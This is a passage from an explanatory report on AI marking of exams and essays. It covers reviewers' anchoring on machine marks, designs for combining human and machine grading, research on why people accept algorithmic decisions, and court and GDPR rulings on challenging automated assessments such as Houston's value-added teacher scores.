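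The experiment has other limits. It was an online survey that took about seven minutes, no real student's grade depended on it, all the teachers worked in one country, and every error was exactly three points. Most importantly, it used an AI label but no working AI system. This let the researchers isolate the label's effect, but a teacher who uses a real system for a term sees its explanations and learns where it goes wrong, which could make the teacher more sceptical or more trusting. Reviewers doing real work also have no list of which answers are correct, so those who are tired or unsure might rely on the machine more than these teachers did.

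The same three researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which some teachers see no suggested mark, some see an AI's mark and some see the mark with a reason. In a larger planned trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), 3,000 teachers will mark real handwritten scripts. A third will mark without AI, and some of the rest will use an assistant that the researchers have made systematically harsh. Neither registration lists results yet.

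Harsh marking is easy to cause by accident. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had language models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. A short instruction to be a strict grader raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 marks out of 35, and three of them stopped grading. On a second exam, the same instruction improved seven models that had been marking too generously, so it probably works by lowering marks. A lecturer who adds one sentence to a prompt could therefore cause the kind of error that the Greek teachers were slower to correct.

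### Reviewers with a working system

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 teaching assistants through a semester of a large economics course at the University of Michigan. The assistants marked 1,366 essays by 354 students. For a randomly chosen half of the students, a program first judged whether the essay met each item in the rubric and drafted a comment. The assistants could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, but had to enter the final score themselves.

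The suggestions didn't reduce marking time, perhaps partly because assistants who had them wrote nearly twice as many words of feedback. Those assistants' scores also agreed more closely with each other, which Lu and colleagues count as a benefit. It may be one, but anchoring would also increase agreement, because it would pull the assistants' scores towards the same suggestion.

The assistants' final judgements matched the program's on 88.7% of rubric items, so they overruled it on about 11%. An expert who separately judged 60 of the essays agreed with the program on 84.6% of items, so the program was wrong on about 15% by the expert's standard. Even if every change the assistants made was a correction, they would have missed more than a quarter of the program's errors, or about 4% of all the judgements. This estimate is rough, because the two percentages come from different sets of essays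 and another expert might have disagreed with the first.

The assistants found over-strict judgements easy to correct and over-generous ones harder to notice. This seems to contradict the Greek result, but the tasks differed. The assistants knew what to look for when the program marked a point as missing, but had less reason to look again when it marked one as present. The Greek teachers already knew which answers were right and only had to decide whether to overrule the mark.

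A machine's output can influence a teacher's mark even when it doesn't suggest one. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese course paper, accompanied by an invented report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers who saw a figure of 7% gave the paper an average of 73.3 out of 100. Those who saw 87% gave it 60.6, and the average fell to 51.6 when four ordinary sentences were also highlighted in red. Some of these teachers may have been deliberately punishing suspected cheating, which isn't anchoring. But teachers who saw the higher figure also rated the paper's logical structure lower, even though the argument was the same.

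Reviewers can also be wrong when they overrule the machine, so telling them to do it more often wouldn't solve the problem. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each question required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the working paper for Ofqual, Williamson compares several ways of combining people and machines. An exam board's choice among them affects the cost and the kinds of error that go undetected.

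Suppose a board has 10,000 essays and a person takes 15 minutes to mark one. Marking them all takes 2,500 hours, or 25 people working 100 hours each. The table shows how four designs compare.

| Design | Risk of anchoring | Human hours | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine marks and a person reviews every mark | High | 2,750 | Wrong marks that look plausible |
| The machine marks and a person checks 10% | High, unless the checker can't see the mark | 250 | Nearly all isolated errors in the other 90% |
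| A person and the machine mark separately, and both marks count | None in the first marking | 3,000 | Errors that both make, and part of any machine bias |
| A person marks and the machine looks for unreliable markers | None in the first marking | 2,700 | Occasional slips by good markers |

**A person reviews every mark.** This removes the saving, though it sounds like the safest design. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) uses the example of a 1,500-word economics essay. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 such essays take 1,000 hours just to read. To check whether the mark is right, a reviewer must also weigh the essay against the mark scheme, which is the rest of the marker's job. If review takes as long as marking, as it did in Michigan, it uses all 2,500 hours. Williamson adds that a second marker should look at any disagreement. If reviewers dispute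 one mark in ten, that takes another 250 hours, and the process takes more time than it would have without the machine.

A board that wants only marks, not comments, could perhaps cut the review to 12 minutes per essay. The total would then be 2,250 hours, a saving of 10% before the board has paid for the software or tested it. Allowing three minutes per essay would save far more, but reviewers would have to read at 500 words a minute with no time left to think, so they would mostly be approving the machine's marks.

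**A person checks a sample.** The large savings come from this arrangement. Suppose the machine gets 200 of the 10,000 essays badly wrong. A random 10% check should include about 20 of them, leaving about 180 that no person reviews. The errors in Massachusetts suggest that reviewers may not notice even the 20 in the sample.

Williamson asks what a board should do if the sample contains a wrong mark that nobody can explain. It may have to re-mark everything, since the same unknown fault could affect any essay. In the example, this means 9,000 more readings, which would take 2,250 hours and cancel the saving when results are nearly due.

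Boards can also have people grade the essays that the machine is likely to get wrong, as Texas does. Williamson warns that this may be unfair, because people and machines apply slightly different criteria, so an essay's mark depends partly on which of them grades it.

**Both mark separately.** The person and the machine don't see each other's marks, so the machine's mark can't anchor the person's. The table's total of 3,000 hours is based on a second person reading the fifth of essays on which the two marks differ most. Having two people mark every essay would take 5,000 hours. But England's boards don't normally have two people mark each script, so for them this method would mean extra work in return for better marks.

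**The machine checks the person.** The person's mark stands unless the machine flags it. On the GRE, e-rater checks the marks essay by essay, but a board could instead use the machine to find markers whose marks are unusual, then retrain them. The table assumes that the machine flags two of the 25 markers and that colleagues re-mark their 800 essays.

This design can work even with a mediocre machine, because the machine's marks only have to be right on average. Suppose they have a random error of six points per essay, which is far too much to decide anyone's grade. Over the 400 essays that one person marks, the random error in the average is only 0.3 points (6/√400). If the board hands out essays at random and compares markers with each other, any general harshness in the machine's marks also cancels out, and a marker who is two points too strict stands out.

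Human graders may need a machine to check their work. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites research showing that people become less consistent when they mark many tests without a break. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), models gave most students lower homework scores than the human grader did. A question-by-question comparison showed that this was mostly because the grader had missed real errors. Using the machine to check a person's grading also leaves a person responsible for every mark.

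### What a second opinion adds

Separate marks have a statistical advantage over reviewed ones. If a person's marks and a machine's have the same typical error s, and r is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

s × √((1 + r)/2)

If s is four marks and the errors are unrelated, averaging the machine's mark with the reviewer's cuts the typical error to 2.8 marks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 3.5. The correlation might reach 0.9 if the reviewer has already seen the machine's mark, and the typical error is then 3.9, so the second opinion adds almost nothing.

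Averaging a machine's marks with an accurate person's marks only halves the machine's bias. For example, e-rater marked essays from China too high, and averaging would have removed half of the excess.

The evidence that combining human and machine marks works better than using either alone is encouraging but thin. In the early GRE data, averaging one person's mark with one from e-rater predicted scores slightly better than averaging two people's marks. Wilkens and colleagues expect that combining human marks with those from their French engine would improve accuracy, but they inferred this from the accuracy of each and did not test it. Williamson also cites *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), which concluded that the evidence for GPT-4's marks was too weak for a testing company to report them unless it combined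 them with human or e-rater marks. That is a reason not to use GPT-4 alone, but it doesn't establish how much combining the marks would improve them.

A board that calls in a second person when grades disagree also has to decide how large the disagreement must be. On the computer vision exam, two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. If the differences follow a normal curve, a threshold of three marks would flag about 36% of scripts even if the machine differed from a human grader no more than another human would. A threshold of six would flag about 7%, but errors of four or five marks would go unflagged.

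The machine's mistakes are harder to catch in essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that sending disagreements to a person was cheap and effective for structured questions with one right answer. For work that needs an overall judgement, it was hardly better than picking the same number of scripts at random, probably because reasonable markers often disagree about such work, so a disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake.

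### Checking the reviewers

The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the machine's mark until the person has entered their own. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends this approach. It takes as much work as ordinary marking, because the reviewer can't rely on the machine's mark.

A simpler measure is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said they noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who notice that a system makes errors may not correct the right ones. Megalokonomou doubts that a general warning is enough. Her team is developing training that shows teachers how and when they are likely to misjudge.

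An exam board could test its reviewers with a method it already uses on examiners. It could mix essays with deliberately wrong machine marks, some too high and some too low, into the reviewers' work and count how many they correct. Williamson says that boards would need to monitor human checking continuously, and with this test they could measure separately how often reviewers catch harsh and lenient errors. Without such a test, a low correction rate could mean either that the machine is accurate or that reviewers aren't reading carefully.

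Reviewers also need to stay in practice. Williamson points out that if machines replaced examiners, fewer teachers would gain experience of marking and take that knowledge back to their classrooms. In the example, a board that checks 10% of essays needs three people instead of 25. If a fault forced it to re-mark every essay, it would urgently need the other 22, and after a few years it might struggle to find them.

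## What makes people accept or reject a machine's judgement of them

A student may feel better about a machine's mark because a person checked it, even if that person missed every mistake. People use the word "legitimate" both for marks that are accurate and for marks that are accepted, but a mark can be one without being the other.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if whoever makes it has the right to do so, which depends on matters such as legal authority, sound evidence and fair treatment. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people affected accept that right. Surveys can measure only acceptance, so Martin and Waldman (2022) say in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that their results don't defend the use of algorithms. They draw on Mark Suchman's definition, under which people see legitimate actions as desirable or proper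 by the norms of their society. The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy more narrowly, as a felt obligation to obey an authority even without personal gain.

A system can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. If a town trusted a handwriting expert to pick its apprentices, nobody would complain, but the choices would have no justification. Conversely, averaging e-rater's marks with human ones worked best in ETS's early test, but ETS decided against it, partly because some users might not have accepted the result.

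A lack of protest is weak evidence that people accept a machine's judgement of them. Wisconsin scored students on their risk of dropping out for years with little protest from them, but many probably didn't know the scores existed.

### Why people care about procedure

Tyler's research on procedural justice found that people will often accept a legal authority's decision against them if they think the process was fair. On this view, people judge a decision partly by whether they were heard, treated the same as others and given reasons. England's 2020 grading did badly on all three. Students had no say, a class's size could determine whether it kept its teacher's grades, and schools were instructed not to tell students their rank.

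*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) sets out two explanations for why procedure matters. People may want a say or an appeal because it helps them get the right result, or because it shows that the authority respects them. Some older experiments support the second explanation. In 1977 Robert Folger found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve their outcome. In 1990 Allan Lind and colleagues found that having a say made a decision seem fairer even when people were heard too late to change it.

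### Separating the process from the outcome

Martin and Waldman tested how much process and outcome each affect whether people see a decision made by a company's program as legitimate. They ran nine online surveys, each with roughly 400 to 540 people. Each person rated 20 to 30 short scenarios about decisions such as whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay or which songs to suggest. Depending on the survey, the researchers randomly varied whether the outcome was good for the person concerned, what information the program used and what safeguards the company offered. Respondents moved a slider to show how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to 100.

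| Scenario | Average rating, good outcome | Average rating, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard mentioned | 33 | −4 |
| The person can appeal | 36 | 18 |
| The decision was partly based on race | −34 | −44 |
| Partly based on race, and the person can appeal | −25 | −33 |

People cared a lot about the outcome. In the first row, good outcomes scored 37 points higher on average than bad ones, and the gap is 44 points in Martin and Waldman's regression, which accounts for the type of decision. An appeal halved the gap between the averages, almost entirely because bad outcomes became 22 points more acceptable. Some of that rise may come from differences between the surveys, because different people rated the scenarios with and without safeguards. Within the survey that varied both outcomes and safeguards, offering an appeal scored 8 points higher on average than only notifying people that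 a program had made the decision.

Other safeguards, such as an outside audit, oversight by a professional and an impact assessment, changed ratings by only a few points compared with a simple notice, and often lowered them.

In Martin and Waldman's study, the chance to appeal didn't make a decision based on race acceptable. Using the day of the week also lowered ratings sharply, so people objected to irrelevant reasons as well as discriminatory ones. The study didn't test school history, but a student who lost a grade because of earlier students' results might well consider that reason irrelevant too.

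In a separate survey, Martin and Waldman described human decisions with the same mix of outcomes and reasons, including race. The average rating was −17, close to the −21 for programs, so the negative ratings for programs didn't simply reflect hostility to computers.

These respondents were judging what happened to other people, and someone whose own job is at stake may react differently. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt therefore asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face. Each made eight choices. The researchers independently varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and which safeguards it included.

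| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reconsiders rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
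| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Putting a person in charge was worth about as much to these job seekers as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

People valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within three points of zero. This suggests that they want appeals for more than reversing mistakes. Otherwise, they should value an appeal more when mistakes are common. Suppose appeals correct half of all wrongful rejections, cutting a 10% error rate to 5% and a 30% rate to 15%. In the table, each percentage point off the error rate is worth about 1.4 points, so the appeal should be worth about 7 points at the 10% error rate and 21 at the 30% rate.

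This flat result might mean that job seekers expected appeals to correct only a tenth of errors. But an appeal would then be worth only 1 to 4 points for the errors it fixed, far less than 15.6. Most of its value would have to come from something else, and respect is a plausible source.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest other explanations. People may doubt that an appeal will work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of one as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Respondents may also not have thought about the arithmetic. They preferred AI suggestions to AI screening by the same small margin whatever the error rate, even though under screening a person sees only the applicants the AI has passed and can't reverse its rejections. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to spend time on an appeal.

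### Students and machine marking

Students' views depend partly on what the mark is for. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course. The students explained pieces of code in plain English, and a program built on GPT-4 marked their explanations. About half also read how researchers had developed the program and saw how accurate it had been on each question.

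On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the program's accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the others, but they were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Both groups preferred immediate feedback from the program to delayed feedback from a person, and were keener to prepare for exams with the program than to be graded by it. The students were taking part for a little extra credit, so even these fairly favourable views come from a setting where a wrong mark did no harm.

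Good results don't guarantee satisfaction. Orgill and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which students who used an automatic marker for mathematical proofs scored 11% higher than those who didn't, but only about half of the users said they were satisfied with it.

When HEPI (2025), a British higher education think tank, asked students how they would respond if AI assessed their exams, 34% said they would put in more effort, 29% less and 27% the same. A student might work harder because the machine seems fair or because it seems harsh, so more effort doesn't necessarily mean approval.

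In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), students compared an AI's marks for their code with a teaching assistant's. Many preferred the teaching assistant, often because they valued human insight, while some trusted the AI because its marking was clearer or its score was higher. Preferring the marker that gives the higher score fits Martin and Waldman's finding about outcomes, but it is a poor way to judge which marker is better.

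Robert Chatley, a computing lecturer at Imperial College London, has used language models to check weekly coding exercises on a course with about 230 students. The marks count for only a small part of the course, and feedback comes back within three working days. Chatley compared the program's output with earlier human marking and found the program right in most cases where the two seriously disagreed. These are favourable conditions for machine marking, yet he told Imperial's student newspaper that he sensed an "undercurrent" of opposition (Daka, 2026, *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*). He put it down to a natural emotional reaction to dealing with a machine.

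In a YouGov survey reported in Schools Week's *Public divided over AI use in schools*, British adults generally supported teachers using AI for administration but were more likely to oppose its use for marking.

### AI interviewers and human decisions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a larger test, a field experiment in hiring for real jobs. Between March and June 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed those in the second, and those in the third could choose between the two.

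At the start of each AI interview, applicants heard that they were speaking to an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test results, then decided whether to offer them a job.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. That is a relative increase of 12%, or about one extra offer per 100 applicants. Those assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In a 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' and still adapted to individual applicants.

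Applicants rated AI and recruiter interviews about equally fair. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter, though only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it. Five percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine.

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may be a main reason, because the AI could interview people as soon as they received the invitation. The AI agent also called applicants who were slow to choose, explained the process and asked for their decision, which may have nudged some of them towards it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have seen the AI as more objective.

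People can also use a system without accepting that it should judge them. The job seekers surveyed by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the interview experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

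Even so, applicants had advantages that England's students lacked in 2020. They could speak for themselves, and a person judged what they said. They knew an AI was involved before they answered its questions, and a fifth of them could choose a human recruiter instead. Rejected applicants could also try another firm, but students had no alternative to the regulator.

In the experiment, the AI collected the evidence and recruiters did the judging, so the results don't show that people will accept a machine's judgement. An exam board that used AI to mark scripts would be giving it the judging that PSG left to people.

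Offering a choice can also backfire. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so an employer could treat choosing the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which, once firms use this information, weaker applicants do worse than if they had been randomly assigned to the AI or a recruiter. If an exam board let students opt for human marking, it would need to hide each student's choice from universities.

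### Can acceptance be manufactured?

If people value a say even when it changes nothing, a review board that rejects every appeal could win a company much of the same acceptance as one that sometimes changes decisions. Martin and Waldman's scenarios mentioned a review board without indicating how often it changed a decision, yet ratings of bad outcomes rose. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's job seekers also valued an appeal they knew almost nothing about.

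Information can have a similar effect. In Orgill and colleagues' study, students who read information about the program thought it was more accurate than the other students did, although both groups used the same program. The information was based on real tests, but an exaggerated accuracy figure might have impressed them just as much.

This is a serious objection to treating approval as proof that a system is fair. A hollow appeal may do harm by satisfying people who would otherwise have pressed for a correction. But an appeal didn't make people accept decisions based on race, and they sometimes recognize a hollow one quickly, as an Irish opposition politician did in 2020 before the results were out.

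Appeals may rarely succeed because the marking was accurate, or because the appeals process is a sham. An exam board could find out which by testing the process with planted errors, and could then publish how many it corrected. If students still trusted the process after seeing that figure, their trust would have a better basis than a promise that someone will look again.

Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, argues that acceptance still matters. In *Ofqual boss* (2026), he says students take national exams on the understanding that their results will have value in education and work. A grade is of little use if universities and employers don't believe it, however accurate it is. He also argues that even technically perfect marking would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for mistakes. RAND, an American research organisation, makes the broader point that algorithms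 need some public acceptance to become part of decision-making in a democracy.

Ofqual regularly measures this confidence. Its *Perceptions of A level, GCSE and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026) covers young people, parents, teachers, universities, employers and the general public.

Bauckham's argument shows that a public qualification needs acceptance, but not that acceptance is enough. Gaining acceptance can also make grades less accurate, as it did when Ireland dropped schools' past results from its grading model. If the public trusts human examiners partly because it doesn't know how often they disagree, some of that trust is as poorly founded as trust in an appeal that offers no real review. Ofqual published figures on marking consistency, which a regulator concerned only with public confidence would have had good reason to withhold.

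## Courts and laws: what a person may demand of an automated assessor

A person who disputes an automated assessment can sometimes challenge it in court. There, public approval of the system matters less than whether the person had a right to check the result, hear the reasons for it or have someone else decide. Some of the fullest rulings on these rights come from cases about teachers, because several American school systems rated teachers by their students' test results.

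### Houston's value-added scores

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' progress in standardised tests. It measures growth, so a teacher whose students start far behind can still score well if they catch up. From 2011 Houston's school district used scores from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a program owned by the software company SAS. A federal court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) outlines the method. The program compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone could throw the estimate off. The resulting index determined the rating:

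| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The district called teachers ineffective if their index, the class's difference from average growth divided by the standard error, was −2 or lower. If a class fell 3 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.6 points, the index would be −1.88 and the rating "below". With a standard error of 1.4 points, the same shortfall would give −2.14 and the lowest rating.

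Some ordinary teachers will get that label by chance. If errors follow a normal curve, the index will fall below −2 each year for about 23 out of 1,000 teachers whose true effect is exactly average. The number would be higher if the standard error left out some sources of error.

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district measured it with these scores wherever it could. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers. Between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the next few years, far fewer than the goal required. The district denied that anyone had lost a job over the scores alone. But it had told four teachers by letter that the reason for ending their contracts was their students' lack of progress, "as reflected by value-added scores".

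### Why nobody could check a score

SAS treated its code and equations as trade secrets and didn't show them to the teachers or the district. The district didn't audit the scores or pay anyone else to. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but the district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from this. The teachers' expert witness couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher.

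Even a teacher who found a mistake couldn't get it corrected promptly. The district explained that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which would cost money and might change other teachers' results.

This happens because each score is a comparison. Suppose a system has only five teachers, whose classes gain 12, 10, 10, 9 and 4 points. The average is 9, so the teacher whose class gained 9 points scores zero. If the last class turns out to have gained 14 points, the average rises to 11, and the teacher who scored zero now scores −2, though nothing has changed in that teacher's classroom.

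Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility", which probably overstates the effect of a single error. Among 5,000 teachers, the same ten-point correction would move the average by only 0.002 points. But the index went to two decimal places, so a teacher on a boundary could still change category. A fault in the shared code could also move many scores at once. It is harder to dispute Smith's conclusion that a teacher who wants to verify a comparison needs to know that the data on everyone else is right too.

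### The due process ruling

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts count a teacher's contract as property, so a public school that wants to dismiss a teacher must give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.

Houston's teachers already had the right to a hearing, to a representative and to cross-examine witnesses, but these rights were of little use against a score they couldn't recalculate. Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who were fired after drug tests. The controllers' urine samples had been destroyed before they could have them tested independently, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, but a description of the laboratory's general methods could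 not show whether it had mixed up their samples.

The district argued that the constitution didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said this didn't allow the district to violate its employees' rights. The company can keep its secrets, but a public body that can't explain a secret algorithm well enough for due process has to stop using it for such decisions. Smith also rejected the argument that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, because the district used the same score to define which teachers were ineffective.

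The ruling was preliminary. The district had asked Smith to throw out the teachers' claims without a trial, and he refused to throw out this one. He didn't order the district to do anything, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

### The claims that failed

The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. Smith dismissed this claim because a policy passes the constitutional test if it has even a debatable connection to a legitimate aim. Under that test, Smith wrote, governments may "use blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that fairly good evidence linked the scores to a teacher's effect on test results.

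Smith cited similar rulings from other states. In Florida, an appeals court had allowed the state to evaluate teachers using tests in subjects they didn't teach or tests their students hadn't taken. In a Tennessee case, the judge reasoned that a civil court can decide a case on a 51% likelihood, so a 68% confidence level was enough for rating teachers.

The Tennessee argument is mistaken, because a 68% confidence level doesn't mean that a rating has a 68% chance of being right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 teachers are average and 100 are weak, and a system flags everyone with an index below −1. It will flag about 143 of the average teachers by chance, so even if it also flags all 100 weak ones, about 59% of the teachers it flags will be average. The constitutional test is so lenient that the scores would probably have passed without this argument.

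Two other claims failed in Houston. The teachers said the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, but Smith held that they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and knew roughly how the system worked. They also said supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the scores, which the district denied. Smith didn't decide whether this happened, because he thought it wouldn't be unequal treatment under the Constitution even if it had.

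The two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Under the settlement, the district could still use a value-added score, even a crude one, if teachers could check it.

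### A score that fell from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, challenged the quality of her score. The state gave her 14 out of 20 for her students' growth in 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 the next year, a rating of "ineffective". Her students' results had hardly changed, and they met the state's standards at more than twice the average rate for the state. She had no way to appeal within the education system, so she sued. *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016) went to the Supreme Court, Albany County, which despite its name is a trial court.

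New York law lets a court cancel an official decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it has no sound basis in reason or takes no account of the facts. Lederman filed statements from seven experts. One problem they described was that students with top marks have little room to grow. For example, the state's model predicted that one of her students would score 399 in maths, up from 394 the year before. The student answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, for a score of 377, which counted as weak growth for Lederman.

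The judge, Roger McDonough, gave too little credit to one part of the state's defence. The state's expert picked the 100 teachers whose students had the most similar earlier scores, and found that three were rated ineffective and 12 were in the next category up. Across the state, the shares were fixed in advance at 7% and 9%. Teachers of high-scoring students therefore did about as well as everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against them. McDonough said that the comparison lacked detail.

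But the state couldn't explain why Lederman's score fell from 14 to 1. Chance is a likely cause, since her classes were small and her next score was back in the "effective" category. That helps to excuse the model's designers, but it is also a good reason not to label a teacher on one year's results. McDonough's most important objection was that the share of teachers in each category was fixed, so 7% would be rated ineffective even if every student in the state improved.

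The judge cancelled Lederman's score and rating but didn't rule on the system as a whole. He considered that question moot because the state had by then introduced an appeal procedure and suspended the use of the scores in employment decisions until after the 2018–19 school year.

The two cases protect people in different ways. The Houston teachers won the chance to argue that they must be able to check their scores, but the court wouldn't consider whether the scores were any good. Lederman persuaded a court that her score was unreasonable, although she had lost neither her job nor any pay. Her case took a year and a half and a great deal of expert help, and the ruling changed only her own score.

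### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over automated decisions, even if no contract is at stake. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

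The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a company can have an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that lenders made the actual decisions.

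The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her with no rights against anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring if it made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's summary, reports that the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

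The same reasoning could apply to an English test that uses only software to mark applicants' writing. If universities rely heavily on the result, the testing company may count in law as the decision-maker, even though a university sends the rejection letter. The company could argue that automated marking is necessary for its contract with the test taker, but that argument may not succeed, because people can mark essays too. Even if it did, the test taker could ask for a person to look at the result.

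It is less clear what the ruling means for a lecturer who approves a machine's mark. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the same university employs the lecturer and uses the software. But a lecturer who almost always accepts the machine's mark "draws strongly" on it in any ordinary sense of the words.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency would say only that its method gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

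An expert appointed by the Austrian court said the agency should disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. With all this, she could have run something close to the independent test that the Houston teachers wanted.

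The CJEU required the credit agency to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must take the matter to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

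For most people, a clear account of which facts counted against them is more useful than a page of equations. But such an account wouldn't have helped a Houston teacher whose score was wrong because of a bug, since it would have correctly described a procedure that the program failed to follow. A regulator or court with access to the secret material might find such a bug if it has someone who can read code.

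Language models make this harder. A university can disclose its prompt, rubric and model version, but nobody can yet reliably explain why the model gave one essay 58 and another 62.

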